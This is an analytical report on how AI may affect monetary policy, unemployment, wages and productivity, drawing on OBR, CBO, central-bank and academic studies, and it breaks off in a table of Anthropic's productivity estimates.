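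Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, argued for lower rates while he was the nominee. If AI lets each worker produce more, firms can pay higher wages without raising prices, and the economy can grow quickly without causing inflation. Productivity statistics arrive late and are often revised, so a central bank that waits for proof may keep rates too high for years, which would reduce employment and discourage the investment that firms need to adopt AI.

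People who make this case often point to the 1990s. In 1996 the Fed, under Alan Greenspan, left its interest rate at 5.25% even though unemployment was low and some of his colleagues wanted to raise it. Productivity growth sped up, and inflation stayed moderate. But the episode is better evidence for waiting to raise rates than for cutting them, since the Fed only held its rate steady in 1996 and had raised it to 6.5% by May 2000.

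The opposing argument is that AI has so far raised spending more than productive capacity, and that it also raises the neutral interest rate (r*). The Minneapolis Fed concluded in August 2026 that AI was moderately heating up the US economy and that lower inflation from AI was possible but not yet evident. Rate cuts could worsen the overheating by reviving housebuilding during the data-centre boom. CBO, too, expects faster productivity growth to help keep interest rates above their average of the past decade.

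The two arguments are partly about different periods. A rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows how they fit together:

interest rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × output gap

The table applies the rule to some invented cases in which AI raises r* by 0.4 points.

| | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Interest rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 3.0% |
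| Capacity rises first | 1.4% | 1.8% | −0.6% | 2.8% |
| Spending rises first | 1.4% | 2.2% | +0.4% | 3.9% |
| Supply and demand back in balance, growth still faster | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0 | 3.4% |

When capacity rises first, the rule supports a rate cut even though r* has gone up. Warsh can therefore accept that AI raises r* and still argue for a cut, but only a temporary one, and only if supply is ahead of demand. The evidence from 2026 fits the third row better. In Britain, AI's contribution to growth in 2026 has come mostly from companies that develop and install it, with little from higher output among their customers. In the United States, AI's clearest effects on prices have been to raise them. AI is therefore a weak reason for cutting rates now, though it could become a good one within a few years.

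Isabel Schnabel, another member of the ECB's Executive Board, thinks that in the long run AI could raise both potential output and r*, and so ease monetary policy without a rate cut, according to Crowdfund Insider's *European Central Bank (ECB) Executive Discusses Impact of Inflation Amid Supply Shocks*. For example, if r* rises from 1.0% to 1.4% while the central bank keeps its real interest rate at 1.5%, that rate goes from 0.5 points above neutral to 0.1 points above it. A rate cut would loosen policy further. In the short run, she expects AI to push prices up, and she warns central banks against counting on productivity gains that have not arrived.

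Central bankers have become less certain in public. At the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, which ended on 1 July 2026, Warsh discussed AI with the heads of the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody there could say with confidence whether AI would make their work easier or harder.

Very different causes can produce the same data, which makes it harder to set interest rates. If unemployment rises because demand is weak, lower rates can help people back into work. If it rises because AI has replaced workers whose skills no longer match the available jobs, lower rates will help them less and add more to inflation. In *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) regard distinguishing these causes in real time as the central challenge for monetary policy.

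## Forecasting employment, unemployment and wages

Official forecasters generally assume that people who lose their jobs to AI will find other work. In their baselines, AI raises output per worker and changes which jobs exist, but it does not change long-run unemployment. The OBR's October 2026 forecast, for instance, includes a productivity gain from AI and still shows unemployment falling back towards 4.1%. If the assumption is wrong, job losses could cancel some or all of the GDP gain. So far, US and French employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, but total employment has held up.

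### Why forecasters expect displaced workers to find jobs

Forecasters estimate an equilibrium unemployment rate, the rate at which inflation is stable. When unemployment is above that rate, the central bank can cut interest rates, which raises spending and hiring until unemployment falls back. A new technology raises long-run unemployment only if it raises the equilibrium rate.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so raise demand for them. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each legal contract by 20%, and the price also falls by 20%. If clients then buy 30% more contracts, law firms need 4% more labour. If clients buy only 10% more, firms need 12% less labour, and some lawyers have to look for other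 work. In that case clients also spend less on contracts in total, and their use of the savings creates some of the jobs those lawyers might take.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, a think-tank study of Britain, estimates that AI's effect on unemployment will peak in the low hundreds of thousands, then fade as AI creates new demand for workers. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) calls mass unemployment improbable because it would require AI to produce huge productivity gains and mainly replace workers rather than help them.

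Historical evidence supports both arguments. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, attribute continued employment and rising wages after earlier inventions to people's broad abilities, which let them move to work that the machines couldn't do. The more of the new work AI can also do, the less useful that history is for forecasting.

### What could keep unemployment high

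The speed of displacement matters as much as its size, and so does the time people take to find another job:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced each year × years each takes to find a job

In the table, AI displaces 5% of workers in every case.

| | Six months to find a job | Two years to find a job |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement spread over ten years | +0.25 percentage points | +1 point |
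| Displacement spread over two years | +1.25 points | +5 points |

Unemployment returns to its old rate in all four cases once everyone has found work. The usual assumption can therefore be right about the long run but badly wrong for the five or ten years that a budget forecast covers.

Job searches take longer when workers' skills or locations don't match the vacancies. A translator may have to retrain, move or accept lower pay. If some people never make the change, the equilibrium unemployment rate rises and the extra unemployment becomes permanent.

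AI can also reduce employment without anyone losing a job. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, points out that junior roles often consist of routine research, analysis and writing. AI can now do much of this work. If firms stop recruiting graduates but keep their existing staff, layoffs stay low while new entrants struggle to find a first job. These firms may also run short of experienced staff ten years later, beyond the horizon of most forecasts.

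When unemployed people stop looking for work, the unemployment rate falls, because it counts only those who are looking. If 50 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 5%. If 20 of them give up looking, it falls to 3.1%, although nobody has found a job. Forecasters therefore need to project employment and hours as well as unemployment.

### The OBR's unemployment scenarios

In its March 2026 central forecast, the OBR projected that British unemployment would rise from 4.8% in 2025 to a peak of 5.3% in 2026, then fall to its equilibrium rate of 4.1% in 2030. The OBR judged that the rise was probably cyclical, meaning it came from weak demand and would pass. But it saw some evidence of a lasting, structural increase, and named higher labour costs and new technologies such as AI as possible causes. The data were consistent with both explanations, because new entrants were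 struggling to find work while few people left their jobs, which could happen either in a weak economy or if AI were replacing junior staff.

The OBR therefore published four scenarios. The table compares their results with the central forecast.

| Scenario | Unemployment rate | Real GDP | Borrowing, average per year | Debt in 2030-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical upside | Falls to 4.1% by 2027-28 | Growth 0.7 pp higher in 2026-27, same level by the end | £16 billion lower | About 3% of GDP lower |
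| Cyclical downside | Peaks at 6.8% in 2026-27, then falls to 4.1% by 2030-31 | Growth 1.6 pp lower in 2026-27, same level by the end | £20 billion higher | Over 4% of GDP higher |
| Technological displacement | Equilibrium rate rises to 5.5% | Unchanged | £9 billion higher | 1.3% of GDP higher |
| Higher labour costs | Equilibrium rate rises to 5.5% | Lower | £15 billion higher | 3.5% of GDP higher |

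In the technological displacement scenario, technology raises unemployment without raising growth. The OBR assumed this result rather than estimating it. New technology replaces some workers and makes the rest more productive, and the OBR set the productivity gain to exactly offset the lost jobs.

That gain is large by the OBR's standards. A rise in the equilibrium unemployment rate from 4.1% to 5.5% would put about half a million more people out of work and reduce employment by about 1.5%, so the remaining workers would each have to produce about 1.5% more to keep GDP unchanged. In the central forecast, AI adds only about 0.6% to output over five years if its contribution builds up evenly. If AI displaced half a million people but raised productivity by less than the scenario assumes, GDP would fall, and the result would look more like the higher labour costs scenario.

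In the displacement scenario, borrowing rises even though GDP does not change. Tax receipts are £6 billion a year lower, because fewer people earn wages and consumers spend less, while welfare spending is £3 billion higher. The cyclical downside costs more over the five years, but its unemployment rate returns to 4.1%, while the rate in the displacement scenario stays at 5.5%.

In October the OBR lowered the peak in its central forecast and moved it to 2027, but kept the equilibrium rate at 4.1%.

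| Unemployment rate | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR, March 2026 | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| OBR, October 2026 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Average of outside forecasters, August 2026 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

The OBR thinks outside forecasters expect higher unemployment than it does in the later years because they assume a higher equilibrium rate. Their average forecast for 2030 is more than halfway from the OBR's 4.1% to the 5.5% in its structural scenarios. Higher employer taxes and minimum wages could explain this gap just as well as AI could, so it does not show that outside forecasters expect AI to cause lasting job losses.

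### Whether wages keep up with productivity

In the standard growth model, workers receive a constant share of national income, so their real wages grow as fast as productivity. If the labour share changes, wages and productivity separate:

real wage growth ≈ labour productivity growth + growth in the labour share

For example, if productivity grows by 1.1% in a year and the labour share falls from 60% to 59.7%, a decline of 0.5%, real wages grow by only 0.6%.

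The OBR's central forecast already has wages growing more slowly than productivity. Real earnings do not grow in 2027, and by 2030 they are growing about half a per cent a year, slightly more slowly than output per worker. The OBR attributes the difference to firms rebuilding their profits after absorbing higher taxes and energy costs, not to AI.

In the technological displacement scenario, each worker produces about 1.5% more than in the central forecast but real earnings are the same, so a labour share of 60% would fall to about 59.1%. Tax revenue falls too, because the government taxes wages more heavily than profits. Assuming that workers get none of the gain from higher productivity is pessimistic, but not extreme when more unemployed people are competing for each job.

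### What CBO assumes

CBO includes AI in its productivity forecast, but cites ageing, immigration and the 2025 reconciliation act to explain its projections of the US labour force. Adding a productivity gain without subtracting any jobs amounts to assuming that displaced workers find other work.

CBO forecasts that AI will add 1% to US output over ten years. A permanent loss of about 1% of jobs would cancel that gain. AI adoption that adds so little to output probably wouldn't displace workers faster than the labour market could absorb them. But forecasters who adopt a much higher productivity figure should also reconsider their employment forecast, because faster adoption would displace more workers each year.

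### What the IMF's 40% counts

The IMF's estimate that AI will affect about 40% of jobs worldwide measures exposure to AI, not expected job losses. In a 2024 study, IMF economists scored occupations by how much the abilities they require overlap with what AI can do, then counted the people working in occupations that scored above the median. These occupations employed about 60% of workers in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people do manual work.

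The IMF also separates jobs in which AI is likely to help workers from jobs in which it is more likely to replace them. According to *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, this judgement depends on the physical and social setting of the work, including whether people would accept AI working unsupervised. For example, judges and legal clerks both read documents, but most people would want a human judge. About half of Britain's exposed workers are in jobs where AI is more likely to take over tasks.

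Even for that half, the IMF's measure does not include a date, the cost of using AI or the number of new jobs, so a forecaster would have to add them. Suppose firms use AI for 40% of the exposed work and save 30% of the labour on it. Then 40% × 40% × 30% = 4.8% of the world's work is no longer needed, before counting any new demand. If this happened evenly over ten years and displaced workers took six months to find another job, unemployment would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. The British assessment also says that researchers still need to establish how well exposure predicts what happens to workers.

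### The evidence on young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for US employers. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared the groups' employment growth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

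Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

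This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay changed little, although the figures exclude bonuses and pay in shares.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second. Among workers over 40, employment grew faster in occupations where people used AI to assist them.

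This makes AI a plausible cause, but the study does not prove it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called AI a flawed explanation for an earlier version of the results. One alternative is that the rise in interest rates after 2022 hit the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' newer data count against this. In a longer-running sample of firms, young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference is 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

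Education is a more serious problem, because allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, to 9.1 points. Adding interest rates and home working reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. A similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

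The size of the gap in the wider economy is also uncertain. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap is smaller in national surveys, with the differences mainly in education, health care and public administration.

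The 19% figure also implies only a small effect on total employment. Exposed occupations accounted for 57% of jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds, and this age group made up less than a tenth of the sample. A shortfall of 21 percentage points in those occupations therefore equals about 12% of the age group's jobs, or less than 1.2% of all jobs. That is an upper limit on the direct effect on young people, because it assumes AI caused the whole gap and none of those affected found other work.

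The Banque de France found a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Finding this pattern in a second country makes it less likely that the US result comes only from ADP's mix of clients. Both results could still have a common cause other than AI, such as the rise in interest rates in both countries.

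Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains much of the decline. AI could still have caused a smaller part of the decline in exposed jobs.

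Surveys of employers are no more conclusive. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). But in a euro area survey that the Banque de France (2026) described in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Both results can be true, because a firm that uses AI well may take customers from its rivals and hire more people even while total employment in its industry falls. Firms that were already growing may also have more money to spend on AI.

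### Whether forecasters have changed their projections

Neither the OBR nor CBO has raised its long-run unemployment forecast in response to the new studies. CBO published its February 2026 baseline after the first version of the US study came out in August 2025, but before the 2026 update and the French and Canadian studies. The OBR finished its October forecast after the US study appeared, but left its equilibrium unemployment rate and its trends for participation and working hours unchanged. It said it would keep monitoring how to reflect the evidence on AI in its productivity and employment forecasts.

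Other official economists read the evidence similarly. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* describes the effect on total US employment as muted so far, but reports growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed occupations. DG Trésor concluded in June that researchers could not yet measure the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest. It did find that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT.

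Leaving the baseline unchanged is defensible while job losses are mostly among new entrants. Losses among experienced workers would be a much stronger reason to change it. Workers outside the 22-to-25 age group hold more than 90% of the jobs in the US sample, so a 2% shortfall among them would amount to more jobs than the entire shortfall among 22-to-25-year-olds.

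## Checking the assumptions against data and past forecast errors

Forecasters can check the AI figure in their baseline against experiments on single tasks, reports from workers and firms, and industry and national statistics. The gains are generally smaller in the broader measures. People in experiments often finish a task 20% to 50% faster, while CBO and the OBR expect AI to add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. These numbers are compatible because a faster task does not always lead to more finished work and many workers hardly use AI. But national statistics are too volatile for forecasters to confirm an effect as small as CBO's within a ten-year forecast.

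### Faster coding and finished software

Researchers can trace the losses most closely in software, where programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which programmers using AI finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, and a study in which it made experienced developers 19% slower.

Results for one task overstate the gain for a whole product. Suppose a program takes 30 hours to code and 70 hours to plan, review and test. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the total falls from 100 hours to 85 and output per hour rises by 18%. Even if coding took no time, output per hour would rise by only 43%.

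Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this loss for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of AI autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

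| Stage of work | Output with AI as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as review. Demand may be a further limit. Developers added more new apps to most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the results could be better.

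A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the developers roughly reached it in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they gained experience. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, the researchers put the gain at about 50%. Each reviewer's load doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the company did not have to undo a larger share of changes.

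Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests more than doubled. He and colleagues did not measure releases, but if releases rose in the same proportion to pull requests as on GitHub, a doubling of pull requests at the company would mean about 20% more releases. The company's developers had unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper bound than an average.

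### What workers and firms report

The ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey covers about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries. In August 2026 three of the bank's economists published its findings on AI in *AI adoption and the productivity promise*. The share of workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the ECB economists estimate that AI saved about 3.8% of hours across the whole economy.

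That may understate the reported time savings, because a small group reported very large savings, which barely affect a median. Users who wrote or debugged code with AI saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used it for this. Research and writing were much more common uses and saved less time.

Comparing the survey with a forecast requires converting the 3.8% to an annual rate. If users saved as much time in 2024 as they do now, the doubling in use raised the saving by about 1.9% of hours in two years, or 0.9 percentage points a year. ECB researchers estimate that AI will add about 0.35 points a year to euro area productivity. For both numbers to be right, a little over a third of the saved time would have to turn into extra output. Workers may spend the rest taking more care, taking longer breaks or waiting for colleagues to finish.

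In June, 56% of users told the ECB they completed more work with AI, and 47% said the quality of their work had improved (Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*). Those who did not produce more most often cited the time needed to check and correct AI's output, which also slowed the software company. The ECB economists nonetheless think the gains may already be partly visible in euro area productivity, which has improved for several quarters (The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026)).

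Managers can compare AI use with sales and staffing, but they still have to guess what would have happened without it. British firms put AI's effect at about 0.5% over three years. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European chambers of commerce, found that labour productivity was higher where more businesses used AI. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, so it is weaker evidence about chatbots and agents, which most forecasts focus on. According to NeuronFeed's summary, a European Investment Bank study of more than 12,000 firms found a 4% gain from adopting AI and attributed it to capital deepening.

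If firms with 30% of a country's workers each became 4% more productive, national productivity would rise by about 1.2%, provided productivity at other firms didn't fall. But firms that use AI well may take customers from their rivals, so adding up only the gains of the successful firms could overstate the effect on the industry.

### Whether industries that use AI have improved more

Industry statistics include both winners and losers. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared US sectors in an August essay for the think tank Economic Innovation Group (2026). Sectors where more firms used AI increased their contribution to national productivity growth more after 2019, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakened the link because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong,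 but Syverson warns that leaving out an inconvenient sector is risky.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, tests six measures of AI exposure, one of them built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted in which industries productivity grew faster, or in which growth in hours worked slowed most. The best predictor of slower growth in hours was how many surplus workers an industry had kept in 2020 and 2021.

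These industry data end in 2024, before the arrival of the agents that produced the largest gains in the software studies. They can rule out a large effect by then, but not one that began in 2025 or 2026. The Kansas City Fed also notes that gains from a major new technology often begin in a few industries, which makes them hard to find in a comparison of a few dozen sectors.

### Why US productivity growth has picked up

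US output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), so the strong quarter has not yet raised annual growth above its average since 2019.

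AI probably did not start the acceleration on its own. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. He thinks AI may be contributing now, and that it becomes a more plausible cause as the faster growth continues.

CSIS argues that the business cycle explains the faster productivity growth. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year while output growth barely changed. CSIS attributes this to firms running down surplus staff from the pandemic, a one-time gain like the one in Britain since early 2024. In the boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output grew by about 5% a year. US GDP grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If growth stayed near that rate, the cyclical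 explanation would be much weaker.

A change in who works can also raise average output per hour. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction, and to a fall in temporary employment. If 90 workers produce $100 an hour each and ten produce $50 each, the average is $95. If two of the ten leave, the average rises to almost $96, although nobody has become more productive and total output has fallen.

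Total factor productivity (TFP) gives the weakest support for an AI boom. CSIS reports that it grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how hard firms used their workers and equipment. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% over the same period. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign that workers have better tools, but that wider efficiency gains have yet to appear. AI investment may explain some of the gap, but so may weak hiring, because capital per hour also rises when growth in hours slows.

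The boom in AI spending contributes less to GDP growth than its size suggests. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations.

The evidence suggests that AI explains little of the acceleration before 2025. It may explain more of the growth since then, but forecasters do not yet have the industry data to tell.

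### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can reduce measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. To benefit from AI, firms have to train staff and reorganize work. Statisticians count the cost of these changes but mostly do not count the result as investment, although they would count an office built by the same employees.

Imagine a firm with 100 employees, five of whom spend two years redesigning its work around AI.

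| Year | Employees redesigning work | Recorded output per employee | Output per employee if the redesign counted as investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 106 | 106 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5% in the first year and rises by nearly 12% in the third, while the true gain is 6%. Some of that 6% is a return on the money spent on the redesign. Because statisticians did not record the redesign as capital, they attribute its return to TFP.

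Syverson's work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggests that, for earlier technologies, TFP growth could be understated for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10%. Near-zero TFP growth is therefore weak evidence that AI has failed. But TFP growth could also be near zero because firms are spending heavily on projects that will never pay off. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs to know whether the firms that reorganised first have become more productive than the others.

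The J-curve also affects the timing of revenue in a budget forecast. Governments collect tax on recorded wages, profits and sales, so unrecorded investment brings in little revenue when it happens. A forecaster who expects a long J-curve should assume a smaller effect from AI for the next five years and a larger one after that, even if the technology improves steadily.

### Forecasters' record on productivity

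US productivity growth averaged nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, but forecasters recognised the acceleration only when it was well under way. San Francisco Fed economists have shown why, using a statistical model that estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. When they gave the model data only up to 1997, the probability was rising, but a high-growth period was still far from certain. The estimate was higher with labour productivity than with total factor productivity (TFP). Forecasters at the time had even weaker evidence, because they were using figures that statisticians later revised.

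Using data to the end of 2025, the same model now gives a 57% probability of high growth based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. If high growth means 3% a year and low growth 1.5%, expected growth is about 2.4% using labour productivity and 1.8% using TFP. The choice between these two standard measures therefore changes expected growth by about five times as much as CBO's adjustment for AI.

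American forecasters were also slow to notice the end of the boom. Long averages, like the 25-year one CBO uses for TFP, can produce both errors. In a simplified example, labour productivity grows by 1.5% a year before 1995, 3% from 1995 to 2004 and 1.5% from 2005 to 2019. An unweighted 25-year average is 1.8% at the end of 1999, although growth stays at 3% for another five years. The average reaches 2.1% at the end of 2004, just as growth falls back to 1.5%, and remains at 2.1% until 2019. CBO weights its average and adjusts it for known changes, which should reduce these errors but would not remove them.

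Britain's OBR made the opposite mistake to American forecasters in the 1990s, repeatedly forecasting a recovery in productivity growth that did not come. The OBR (2025) acknowledges that its successive forecasts were too optimistic and that it lowered its medium-term assumption from about 2.2% to 1¼% over ten years. Thwaites and Christensen show that the largest single cut was 0.6 percentage points, in November 2017, and another followed in November 2025. They calculate that productivity growth averaged only 0.5% a year in the decade after the financial crisis. A forecaster who expected annual growth of 2.2% when the actual rate was 0.5% would overestimate output per hour by almost 9% after five years.

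Some of that forecast error came from the data on hours worked, which the ONS revised in September 2026. But the revision hardly changed growth in output per worker, so the forecasts that mattered for tax revenue were still much too high.

The American record supports raising a forecast before the evidence is conclusive, but the British record shows the risk of forecasting a recovery because it seems overdue. Small, frequent revisions would reduce the harm from raising a forecast too late or too early. Thwaites and Christensen suggest that the OBR review its productivity judgement every year and publish its conclusions before it prepares the full forecast.

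### How long the data take to settle

Early estimates of productivity growth can change by far more than AI's assumed effect. BLS revised its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8% (Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*) and its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1% (24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026)). The third-quarter estimate of 3.6% predates a 0.9 percentage point upward revision to GDP growth, which Chinn (2026) reported on 25 November in *Upward Revision in GDP*. If hours stay the same, that revision alone would raise productivity growth to about 4.5%.

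Longer averages are steadier, but revisions still change them. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters, going back to the spring of 2024. Together with new data for the fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, a change twice as large as CBO's estimate of AI's effect. British figures can be even less reliable. Official data showed output per hour falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025, but Thwaites and Christensen calculated a rise of 1.6% when they used tax records to correct the number of people in work.

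Even with perfect data, a small effect would take years to detect. Suppose annual productivity growth typically varies by about 1 percentage point around its trend. A forecaster who knew the old trend exactly would need about eight years to be reasonably sure that it had risen by 0.7 points. Confirming the OBR's 0.2 points would take about a hundred years, and CBO's 0.1 points about four hundred. An extra 2 points would stand out after about a year. National productivity data can therefore quickly show that an AI assumption is far too low, but not whether 0.1 points is a better assumption than 0.2.

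### What should change the figure

Forecasters have to rely on evidence from earlier in the chain when making small changes to their AI figure, and use national data only for large ones.

| Evidence | Reason to raise the figure | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use at work | More people use it daily and for longer tasks | Use stops spreading |
| Checking AI's output | Takes less time as models improve | Takes up most of the time saved |
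| Finished products | Software releases and their use catch up with coding | More code, but no more software that people use |
| Industries | Heavy users of AI improve more than others, after allowing for surplus staff | No difference in data for 2025 to 2027 |
| Hiring | Productivity keeps growing quickly when firms hire again | Productivity growth falls back when firms hire again |
| TFP, adjusted for how hard firms use their workers and equipment | Faster growth for several years | Little growth long after firms have reorganised |

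Evidence on finished products and hiring deserves the most weight over the next two years. Wider use alone is a weak reason to raise the figure, because CBO and the OBR already assume that adoption will grow. A fall in the time workers spend checking AI's work would be more informative, since it would let firms turn more of the hours they already save into output.

Surveys give forecasters new evidence within months and detailed industry data take a year or two, but a full check of a five-year forecast takes longer. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), published in June, assesses projections made in July 2020 for the financial year 2024-25. On the same schedule, the OBR will assess in June 2032 the last year of its November 2025 forecast, the first to include 0.2 percentage points for AI.

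## AI companies' growth forecasts in the same units as official ones

An extra 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points of growth a year would take decades or longer to confirm in national statistics, but some AI executives expect growth that anyone would notice within a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers growth of 10% to 20% a year plausible. Even 10% growth implies a boost from AI more than 80 times as large as the one CBO expects. Anthropic's economists publish much smaller estimates, the lowest of which overlap with official ones.

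To compare these forecasts, the calculations below use CBO's 1.8% annual growth as a common baseline. The difference between a forecast and 1.8% is the extra growth, and compounding gives its effect after ten years:

output relative to the baseline = ((1 + forecast growth) ÷ (1 + baseline growth))^10

An extra 1.8 pp, for instance, doubles annual growth from 1.8% to 3.6%, which leaves output 19% above the baseline after ten years, since (1.036 ÷ 1.018)^10 = 1.19. Growth of 10% a year would make output 2.2 times the baseline, and 20% would make it 5.2 times. Labour productivity estimates convert to GDP this way only if total hours worked stay the same.

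### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 pp a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years, equivalent to about 1.1 pp of TFP growth. Its researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would take a professional with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The researchers applied Hulten's theorem, weighting each task by its share of working time and of national pay. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

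Anthropic stressed that its estimate was not a prediction. It assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years, which is optimistic, and that AI never improves on the models of 2025, which is very pessimistic. It also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates tracked the actual times almost as well as the developers' own estimates did, but Claude's tended to be too long. Overestimating how long people need without AI makes the time saved look larger.

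Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, using a million consumer conversations and a million records of mostly business use.

| What the estimate allows for | Consumer conversations | Mostly business use |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 pp a year | 1.8 pp a year |
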